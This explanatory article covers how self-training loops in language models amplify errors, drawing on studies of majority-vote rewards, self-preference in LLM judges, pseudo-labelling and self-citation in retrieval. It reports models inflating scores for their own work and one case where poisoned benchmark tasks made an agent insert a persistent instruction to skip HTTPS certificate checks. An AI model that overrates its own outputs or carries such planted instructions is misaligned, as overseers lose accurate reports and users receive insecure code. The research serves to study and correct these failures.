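# How self-training loops amplify a model's existing biases and errors, and why the risk grows where answers cannot be checked

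## What a self-training loop is

A self-training loop repeatedly trains a machine-learning model on material the model itself produced. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, this material consists of answers the model wrote, its evaluations of those answers, or both. Each updated version of the model then produces the material for the next round. Such loops can improve a model's performance with little human labour. They can also strengthen the model's existing errors and biases, because the same model may both make a mistake and select it for training. The outcome therefore depends largely on what selects the answers.

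### Probabilities and how training changes them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

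The software usually produces an answer by drawing tokens one at a time according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and an answer with a probability of 60% appears about six times in ten. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation: developers collect example answers, and training raises the probability of each one given its prompt. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy and maximises

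log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

where π is a probability under the model in training, π₀ the same probability under the frozen copy, β a constant that scales the comparison, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two answers counts, so training can widen it by pushing the rejected answer down as well as by lifting the chosen one. Reinforcement learning attaches a number, the reward, to each answer the model samples, and shifts probability toward the answers with higher rewards so that the average reward rises.

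None of these procedures checks whether an answer is true. If the chosen answer in a pair is wrong, DPO trains the model to prefer it over the right one just as efficiently. Whether the model learns correct answers therefore depends on where the examples, pairs and rewards come from.

### One round, four sources of signal

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, divide each round into generation, reward and optimization. The model writes candidate answers, some mechanism scores or sorts them, and the model is then updated using the result. A filter that keeps or drops answers leads to supervised fine-tuning, a ranking to preference training, and a numerical score to reinforcement learning. The updated model then writes the next batch, which makes the procedure a loop. Yang and colleagues class Self-Instruct, an earlier method, separately because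 it makes only a single pass from a fixed model. In that method, a model generates instructions and answers, then trains on a filtered set of them.

Take an invented case. A coat costs $100; a shop cuts the price by 20% and later raises the reduced price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The right answer is $96, since 20% of $80 is $16. Suppose the model puts 60% of its probability on the tempting answer, $100, 30% on $96 and 10% on other amounts, and that ten samples come out in just those proportions. A selection step keeps some of the ten. A fine-tuning step then moves the model's probabilities halfway toward the proportions among the kept answers. (Real updates are much less tidy, but the direction is the same.)

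| What selects the answers | Answers kept | $100 (wrong) after the update | $96 (right) after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the loop copies every output | all ten | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement among the samples | the six that give $100 | 80% | 15% |
| The model's own verdict, if it approves every $100 and one $96 | seven | 73% | 22% |
| An outside check, here an answer key | the three that give $96 | 30% | 65% |

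After a second round, the wrong answer reaches 90% with the majority vote, while the right answer reaches about 83% with the answer key.

Copying is the simplest arrangement. It causes model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' unfiltered text lose variety. Loops based on agreement usually use a majority-vote reward, which goes to every sample that matches the model's most frequent answer. In loops based on verdicts, the model or a copy of it judges the answers. The best-known example is Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from 2024. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's judgment, such as an answer key, a program's test suite or a proof checker. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a loop can include verifiers, teacher models and other external parts and still count as self-training, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision.

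The two middle rows of the table could have shown the opposite result. If $96 had been the most frequent answer, the vote would have strengthened it. A model may also recognise a right answer more reliably than it writes one, and its verdicts would then resemble the answer key.

### Inheritance and amplification

On a task with a right answer, an error is an answer that a sound outside check would reject, such as $100 for the coat. A bias is a systematic tilt in what a model writes or scores highly, and it exists only relative to a stated standard. Answers that average 400 words are biased toward length only if they exceed a stated standard, such as the length readers choose when the content is equal. Some biases, such as a habit of treating equal percentage increases and decreases as if they cancel out, produce errors. Others, such as ending every letter on a cheerful note, may never produce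 an answer that anyone could mark wrong.

Amplification means that a bias or error grows stronger over rounds of training. A model that assigns 60% probability to the wrong price, then 80%, then 90%, has amplified its error, whereas one that is still at 60% after five rounds has only inherited it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure the same quantity against the same standard before the loop starts and again as it runs, because a bias found in the final model may have been the same size all along. Amplification can also occur while average accuracy rises, since a loop can correct a thousand scattered errors while strengthening a systematic one.

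An inherited flaw can do harm even if it doesn't grow. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites the instructions of another. Tasks in a contaminated benchmark led the first agent to add a standing instruction to bypass HTTPS certificate verification, a security check on web connections. Later versions kept the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The flaw was in written instructions rather than a model's weights, so the case is similar to the loops described above but not the same. It still clearly shows that a fault can persist after its cause is gone.

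### Checkable tasks and loops that use a check

A task can have an objective, checkable answer, but that offers no protection if the training loop includes no outside check. Anyone could write the answer key for the coat problem in seconds, but the majority-vote loop never uses one and moves the model further from $96. The same problem arises in a loop where a model grades computer programs by reading them when it could have run them.

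On a subjective task, the loop can rely only on copying, agreement or someone's judgement, because no outside check can determine the best answer. Competent people can disagree about the best opening for a eulogy. Many real tasks are only partly subjective. For example, software can count the lines of a sonnet, but it has no comparable test for whether the sonnet is good.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the possible signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with signals higher in the ranking, and that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot. This slightly overstates how well self-training works on checkable tasks, because it assumes that the loop uses the check.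 The evidence also comes from a survey of 1,250 papers, about three quarters of them posted in 2026, rather than from an experiment that held a task fixed and varied the signal. Some of the pattern could therefore reflect other differences between mathematics and, say, essay writing.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a system generating its own training data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad, so the criterion must come from outside. The researchers built a loop with an outside criterion. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, wrote code inside a simulated computer network, and they measured how much storage space the code freed. The next round's training data included only the steps from attempts with a net gain, plus a small set of older text meant to prevent forgetting. In one of three lineages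 of the model, the average space taken over per run in offline tests rose from about 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after one round of training and 25.6 after twelve. Most of the gain came in the first round, and much of the later movement was within the margins of error. Because all three lineages used the storage signal and differed only in which earlier data they kept, the experiment shows that a loop with an outside check can work but does not test the claim about internal criteria. That claim looks too strong, because a model's judgments can be imperfect and still carry some information.

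### Classifiers that learned from their own labels

Self-training is decades older than language models. One of the earliest results on the subject comes from Scudder (1965), *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, which analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and derived the long-run probability of error. This version does not reach the optimum, but in any practical case it performs almost as well.

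Self-training later became a standard technique for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, set out the steps:

1. Train a classifier on a small set of items with true labels.
2. Run it on a large set of unlabelled items.
3. Take the items on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and add them to the training set with the predicted labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels.
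4. Retrain and repeat until no items remain or none passes the threshold.

Amini and colleagues point out that if the classifier labelled everything at once, retraining would only return a classifier that performs like the first. Without selection, the starting errors pass through unchanged, as in the copying row of the coat table. Selecting labels by confidence makes improvement possible, but it can also amplify errors. A low confidence threshold admits many wrong labels, while a very high one puts too much trust in a confidence measure that a small labelled sample may already have skewed. Zhu's lecture slides, *Semi-supervised classification*, list "Mistakes reinforce themselves" among the method's drawbacks and suggest removing a pseudo-label when the classifier's confidence in it drops as one remedy.

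In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in neural networks. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and used the network's own predictions as labels for most of the training images. With only 500 true labels, the naive version of the loop misclassified 52.44% of the validation images. The network was fitting its own wrong predictions, which they call confirmation bias. To track this, they measured how heavily the network concentrated its probability on particular categories for the images it got wrong, and found that its certainty in wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

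Part of the trouble was that only about one image in each training batch of 100 carried a true label. Requiring at least 16 truly labelled images per batch cut the error to 35.08%. Arazo and colleagues then added mixup, which reduces overconfidence by blending pairs of images and their labels, and the error fell to 13.68%.

The naive loop also seems to have helped when it started with 4,000 true labels and done harm when it started with 500. With 4,000, its error was 11.40%, against 19.26% for a network trained on the true labels alone. With 500, training on the true labels alone gave an error of 43.64%, lower than the loop's. The comparison is rough, because the figures for labels alone come from a different set of images and from networks with extra safeguards against overfitting. An image classifier only labels pictures that already exist, whereas a language model in a loop often writes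 the items as well as grading them, so its errors can enter the data at both steps.

### Why developers build such loops now

The simplest reason to use a self-training loop is cost. Yang and colleagues note that expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale, while a model can generate and process text continuously. They also argue that once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, the supervisors' feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. This argument is weaker where people can check work they could not have produced, such as a long proof that a proof checker accepts. Developers also hand over more of the engineering work of building a model because models can already do much of it.

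In the core of the research collection that Chen and colleagues assembled, the number of papers per quarter grew from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, although their search method favoured recent and busy topics. In nearly all of the work they surveyed, software generates the training signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. The value of that audit depends on what people check. Pu and colleagues cite research by Song and others in which the scores a system used to accept its own updates could rise even as correctness by an external measure fell.

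## How a model misjudges its own work

When a loop selects answers by the model's own judgment, the same weights produce and grade each answer. If the model in the coat example checks its answer by reworking the problem, it will probably get the wrong price of $100 again and approve it, because it still lacks the knowledge it needs to spot the error. A model could reject most wrong answers from other sources and still approve nearly all of its own wrong answers, because those match what it gets when it works the problem itself.

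*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about healthy rats that had developed it. The researchers then had GPT-4 list the faults and revise the translation, twice. It changed the wording but kept the reversed meaning. The human score was −11 for both the first draft and the second revision, on a scale where 0 is perfect, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0. GPT-4 detected that the first draft was poor, but not that the revision hadn't fixed it.

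The link between answering and judging also appears across models, as those that are weak at a task tend to be weak at grading it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open models answer questions with known answers, then compare their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right, models that were more accurate on the task picked it more often. The correlation between accuracy and correct picks was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation).

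### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality, measured independently, warrants. Xu and colleagues start from the average inflation over n answers:

inflation = (1/n) × Σ (judge's score − independent score)

The second revision of the Yoruba sentence contributes 0 − (−11) = 11 points. A positive average doesn't yet prove self-preference, because some judges are generous to everyone. Subtracting the inflation on other models' answers removes that general generosity:

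self-preference = inflation on the judge's own answers − inflation on other models' answers

If a model gives its own essays 8 and other models' essays 7, while human readers give both 6, it overrates its own essays by 2 points and the others by 1, so its self-preference is 1 point. The independent score comes from human readers here, but it can also come from an answer key or from other models, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from that choice.

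In many self-training loops, every candidate answer comes from the model that judges it. If the model overrates all its answers equally, their ranking doesn't change, though the overrating still matters when the loop keeps every answer above a fixed score or compares the model's answers with human ones. The ranking can change when the model overrates some of its answers more than others, so it is important to know which features of an answer lead the model to overrate it.

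### Familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), which first circulated in 2024, was an early comparison of models' judgments of their own replies with human votes. It used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared two models' replies to the same query. Eight of those models judged the pairs again, seeing each pair in both orders. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%). When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 (42%). This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three of the weaker models had a negative gap, meaning they underrated their own replies.

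Some of GPT-4's gap may arise because people preferred its reply in 88% of the pairs. When a judge is uncertain and leans toward the kind of reply that usually wins, it will miss many of the pairs where people preferred the other one.

The prompts didn't tell the judges who had written which reply. Wataoka and colleagues therefore looked for something in the text itself and tested perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model:

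perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to each next token, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six open models they could test preferred low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most judges the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the replies was their own. This suggests that the judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it, and favour their own because it is the most familiar to them. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain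 its perplexities.

If familiarity matters, rewriting the answers should weaken a model's preference for its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Llama 3.1 models in *Beyond the Surface*. They measured how much more often each model chose its own answer than a panel of two other models chose that same answer. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite all the answers in a common style. The smaller Llama's excess fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2, and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting left the content nearly unchanged, so much of the original preference must have come from style. The remaining preference could reflect content or traces of the original style.

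A judge's preference for low-perplexity answers is probably the known distortion that matters most in a self-training loop. Low perplexity means that the model was already likely to write the answer, so a judge that rewards it gives its highest scores to the answers the model already tends to produce.

### Length, position and manner

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. The comparison with people is necessary because longer answers are often better, so a judge that favours them may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme case, an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long medical answers kept their high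 scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

The judges in PRIMEAPE also favoured whichever answer came first. This bias is easier to deal with, since a developer can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If the order is random, the bias adds noise to the selection without pushing the model in any direction. A preference for length is worse because the model controls how long its answers are, so training can make them longer.

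There is less evidence that judges favor a confident manner. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists rewarding an authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong, among the documented biases of judges, but it relies on earlier work and gives no figure for the size of the effect. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues had judges explain their verdicts, which did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to people's. The explanations could support a verdict consistently even when people had preferred the other answer, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that the judge chose well.

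### Ten rounds of revision

The Yoruba sentence comes from a larger experiment in which Xu and colleagues had six models revise their own work over ten rounds, without retraining them. In each round the model listed the faults in its current version, wrote a new version, and kept it only if it gave that version a higher score. The tasks were translating into English from four languages with relatively little training data, writing a text that contained about 30 given words, and solving math problems.

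To judge translations, the researchers mainly used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference, and converted its scores to the models' scale of 0 to −25. GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose from round to round, but the BLEURT scores did not improve. As a check, a graduate student scored samples of 50 translations from Yoruba, taken before the first round and after the tenth, and found no measurable change in quality. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's inflation of its own scores grew from 8.06 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 19.6 to 21.9.

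The rule for keeping revisions explains part of this growth. It keeps revisions that score higher, whether the text improved or the judge overrated it. Overrated texts would accumulate over ten rounds even if the judge's errors were purely random. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from self-preference, but both affect a self-training loop that keeps its highest-scoring answers.

A model can also improve while increasingly overrating its own work. In the word-inclusion task, GPT-3.5-Turbo at first used all the required words in only about 2% of its texts. By the fifth round it managed about 20%, a gain that a simple text search could confirm, but its own estimate of its progress rose much faster. GPT-4 began at about 40% and had trouble finding the few words it had left out, probably because only the omissions it tended to overlook remained.

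The models in this study are several generations old, and one person did all the human scoring. The stronger models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini, inflated their translation scores less than the open models did, so it was unclear whether further progress would remove the problem.

### Measurements on models of 2026

It has not removed it in medicine, at least by the standard that Ansari and colleagues use. They took 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and had eight models answer each one. The group included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without names and in random order. For every answer the researchers computed

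answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average was +1.22 places, and all eight models had a positive result, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. The preference persisted with and without a list of grading criteria. The judges evidently don't need to be told who wrote an answer to favour their own, since the preference shrank slightly, by 0.094 places, when the researchers showed them who had written what. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation.

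No physician ranked the answers, so the independent standard here consists of other models. A model that gives great weight to completeness will write complete answers and also rank complete answers highly. It is applying the same criterion consistently, and the other seven models could be wrong. In a self-training loop, this consistency is a problem whichever models are right, because the same criterion both shapes the answers and selects among them.

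In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues compared the preferences of model judges with those of people. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a writer from the same model family, the judge favoured the writer's answers more than people did. The preference was clearest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same kind of family preference among Qwen-based models that handle both images and text. It also found some self-preference in every model it tested, though relatively little in GPT-4o. Replacing the judge in a self-training loop with an older copy of the model, or with another model from its family, may therefore reduce this bias less than it seems to.

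In contrast, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found little average self-preference on a task that software can score. Models had to call software tools correctly, and GPT-5.4 graded the results of five models, including itself. On average, it scored its own work 0.012 higher than the software did, well within the range of −0.024 to +0.034 for the other four. But when grading whether the calls came in the right order, it overrated itself by 0.172 and no other model by more than 0.008. An average close to zero can therefore include a large, specific bias, which a self-training loop could reinforce over many rounds.

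### Models that cite their own texts

A model can favour its own text when it chooses which sources to rely on, as well as when it scores answers as a judge. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up texts related to a question and the model answers from them with citations. They began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for questions such as which Twitch streamers are currently the best. The model wrote ten answers from these pages, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which the researchers added to the sources for the next round.

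The researchers ran 1,528 of these simulations on 1,019 different questions, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The answers collapsed in 79.6% of them. For questions that compare named things, collapse meant that all ten answers in a round mentioned exactly the same ones; for more open questions, it meant that every pair of answers the researchers sampled said essentially the same thing. No collapse occurred in control runs without self-written articles. In one set of 101 questions, the share that had collapsed rose from about 3% at the start to 22.8% after a single self-written article replaced one of the original pages.

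The models cited their own articles far more often than they would have if they had chosen sources at random. In the set that Druck and Smith analysed most closely, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles it had written, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% of those it classed as human-written. AI authorship alone therefore explains little of the difference.

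The self-written articles did have an advantage in quality; for instance, they answered the question more directly. Druck and Smith therefore had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight aspects of quality. Among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the others. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, the estimated effect of self-authorship was 26 percentage points.

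Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score the sources' quality to test whether the model cited its own texts more than its own scores would justify, and it did. The scores don't establish that human readers would find the sources equally good. Each self-written article also grew out of an earlier answer to the same question, so the model may have cited it because it agreed with the conclusion the model was about to reach. The experiment cannot separate this from a preference for style. Druck and Smith also did not test whether one model over-cites another's articles, or show that collapse is happening on the real web. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so everything the simulations demonstrate happened without training.

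### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and counting how often it chooses them cannot distinguish this from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues could separate the two because their questions had known answers. They found that most of the preference was justified for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. They examined pairs with one right and one wrong answer in which the model had chosen its own. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, Qwen's choice was right in 96.6% of these cases and Llama's in 95.2%. On factual questions and programming, both models were right in roughly 81% to 89% of such cases.

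When Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Larger models tended to do this more than smaller ones. Most of a strong model's votes for itself can still be correct, because it makes few errors. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 pairs and always chooses it, but also chooses its own wrong answer in 86% of the other five. About 96% of its votes for itself are then correct, yet it selects most of its own wrong answers, which selection in a self-training loop is supposed to remove.

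Two studies seem to disagree about whether larger, more capable models favour their own answers less, partly because they measured the bias differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared how often a judge voted for its own answers with how often a panel did. The gap fell from 41.7 percentage points in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 2.1 in one with 14 billion. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models and found that more capable ones were often no less biased, and some were more so. It used only pairs of answers that two strong models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and it subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve the judge's own answers. An average over all pairs improves when a model gives more good answers, whereas near-ties show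 how it chooses when quality gives little guidance. Both studies relied on other models to score quality, and those models agreed with people in 74% of a sample of cases in the first study and about 80% of deliberately difficult cases in the second.

An average can mislead in another way. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the usual measure into two parts:

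bias = (share of own answers that are worse × votes for them) − (share that are better × votes withheld from them)

Suppose that 20% of a judge's own answers are worse than the alternative, and it votes for 60% of those. It then gives undeserved credit to 12% of all its answers. If it also doesn't vote for 15% of the other 80%, it denies deserved credit to another 12%. Its net bias is zero, even though it approves most of its worse answers.

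Roytburg and colleagues tested how much a judge's preference for its own inferior answers depends on authorship. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be guessing when it compares two solutions, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong one by chance. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, authorship does not add to the preference. Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In about half of the experiments, the excess was no longer statistically significant.

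The remainder was very uneven, as a few of their results show. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests to a chat assistant.

| Judge and task | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
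| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The larger models in the table still have a considerable excess even in mathematics, although the figure for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 wrong answers. For open requests, other models again judged which answer was worse.

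The control shows how much of the error comes from authorship, but not how much harm the error does in a loop. If a judge gives half its vote to a wrong answer, that answer enters training whether or not the judge would have made the same mistake with another model's work. The pattern of the errors matters more. When an uncertain judge picks at random, its mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, whereas the mistakes of a judge that favors familiar or longer text all point in the same direction.

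Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict may reduce the errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reasoning lowered the rate at which models chose their own wrong answers in mathematics and on factual questions, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent results with their control, and in the Qwen models the excess seemed to rise. The rate measured by Chen, Wei and colleagues is more relevant to a self-training loop because it shows how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

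## How repetition turns a small bias into a fixed one

If a judge slightly prefers one kind of answer, one round of training changes the model only a little. The next round starts from a model that already writes that kind of answer more often, and shifts it further in the same direction. Researchers have analyzed several simplified loops, and in most of them the size of the initial bias affects how long the loop takes to reach its end point, but not what the end point is.

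### How a majority vote compounds

In the coat example, each round moved the model halfway toward the selected answers, which was an arbitrary rule. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the step from an objective that developers commonly use in reinforcement learning. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind has no answer key.) Training looks for the model that maximises

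average reward − β × distance from the old model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the old model. The best trade-off has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and e is about 2.718. A majority-vote reward is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for any other. The step therefore multiplies the weight of the favoured answer by e^(1/β), leaves the other weights alone, and rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the favoured answer had probability p, it now has

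p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), because the rescaling cancels out:

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

If β = 1 and a favoured answer starts with a probability of 40% (odds of 0.67), one fully optimised round raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 64%. A second round raises the probability to 83% and a third to 93%.

The growth depends on the penalty measuring distance from the previous round's model, as it does in this derivation. If the penalty instead measured distance from the original model, the same vote would lead to the same optimum every round, and the answer would stay at 64% however long the loop ran.

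He et al. prove that the favoured answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer is the most frequent in every round and becomes more probable each time. The proof also requires each update to move at least a fixed fraction of the way to the optimum, because ever-smaller steps could leave the probability short of 1. If every update reaches the optimum, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, a cut of about 63% at β = 1. The final model can still vary its wording, because the different texts that lead to the favoured answer keep their original proportions.

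To check the theorem, the researchers trained a model separately on each of four mathematical problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the most frequent answer stayed the same throughout training. Its share started between 7% and 15% and passed 98% within 50 steps, so an answer can take over from a small lead.

The first assumption is less safe with fewer samples. Suppose that two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, and that the loop draws eight samples per question, the usual number in He and colleagues' experiments. The less likely answer then wins the vote outright about 26% of the time. At β = 1, fully optimising on one such vote raises its probability from 45% to 69%, making it the more likely answer. Smaller updates reduce this risk because later votes can undo an unlucky one, but chance can still decide which of two similarly likely answers the loop fixes in place.

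### Better on average, more certain where it is wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it favours the right answer, with a probability of 50%. On the other 40 it favours a wrong answer, also at 50%, and gives the right one 30%. The majority-vote loop at β = 1 then produces these results:

| Round | Right answer on the 60 questions | Right answer on the 40 questions | Average accuracy |
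|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A developer who tracks only the average score sees steady progress, but the model still favours the right answer on the same 60 questions as at the start. The original model could already have scored 60% if its most frequent answer had been taken from many samples for each question. Training makes the model give that answer in a single sample, which saves computation but corrects none of the 40 errors.

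Repetition also makes the errors harder to correct later. For any one of those 40 questions, ten samples from the original model would include the right answer about 97% of the time. After three rounds the figure is about 25%, and it falls toward zero with more rounds. An outside check, such as an answer key, can only select right answers that the model still produces, so it helps less if developers add it after the loop has run for a while.

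Average accuracy can also fall. If the model had favoured the right answer on only 30 of the 100 questions, its accuracy would have dropped from 36% to 30%. In the longer training runs by He and colleagues, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### Rewarding the most probable text

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, studied loops in which one model both writes and scores the answers. To make the mathematics manageable, they replaced the model's written verdict with the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the response. The reward for a text is then higher the more likely the model was to write it, and the update becomes

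new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × log(old probability)) = (old probability)^(1 + β)

Each round therefore raises the ratio between any two responses' probabilities to the power 1 + β. At β = 1 the ratio is squared, so if a model starts out split 55 to 45 between two responses, the favoured one's share rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and then just over 96% in four rounds. The factor multiplying the odds grows with the lead, whereas a majority vote multiplies them by the same factor every time.

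β has opposite meanings in the two papers. He and colleagues multiply the penalty for moving away from the old model by β, so a large β slows the loop down. Fu and colleagues divide the penalty by β in their main formula, which means a large β speeds the loop up. Their appendix instead multiplies the penalty by β, and the power there is 1 + 1/β. The penalty is the same size in all these versions when β = 1.

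The two rewards can also favour different answers. A majority vote counts answers, while the log-probability reward applies to whole texts. This matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose it has twelve ways of phrasing the right answer, each with a probability of 5%, and four stock phrasings of a wrong one, each with 10%. The right answer leads by 60% to 40%, so a majority vote would strengthen it. But squaring the probability of each text cuts the right answer's share to 43% after one round and 16% after two. A reward for probable text therefore favours stock phrases, whether or not they are correct.

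Wataoka and colleagues found a preference for low-perplexity text in most of the open models they tested, but the log-probability reward exaggerates this preference, because real judges read an answer and write a score. The strength of the preference greatly affects how fast a split widens. If two responses are equally good and the judge gives familiarity a tenth of the weight it has in Fu and colleagues' model, each round at β = 1 raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1.1. The 55 to 45 split then reaches only 57% after four rounds and takes 29 to reach 96%.

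### A guarantee of confidence

Fu and colleagues present their analysis as an explanation of why self-rewarding succeeds. Their main theorem limits how often the trained model will lack confidence in its own top response. After T rounds with n samples each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

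1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

In this bound, c is the lowest probability that any top response has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely one. The starting model affects the bound through κ₀, the average over prompts of 1/(probability of the top response). A model that gives its top response 60% on every prompt has κ₀ = 1.67, and one that gives it 100% has κ₀ = 1.

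A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large κ₀. Fu and colleagues show that with too few samples, no method can reliably make such a model confident in a single round. Over several rounds, however, the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially. They conclude that the loop overcomes a poor starting point, and call its self-correction a "theoretical safeguard against model collapse".

The conclusion is too broad, because the theorem defines the optimal response as whichever one the model itself finds most likely. A model that always answers $100 in the coat example meets this standard perfectly. The idealised update raises probabilities to a power above 1, which never moves a less likely response ahead of a more likely one. Over the rounds, the probability concentrates on the response that was most likely at the start. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the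 model consistent with itself rather than fitting it to any outside preference. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that these loops become stable, but the model improves only if its most likely responses were good to begin with.

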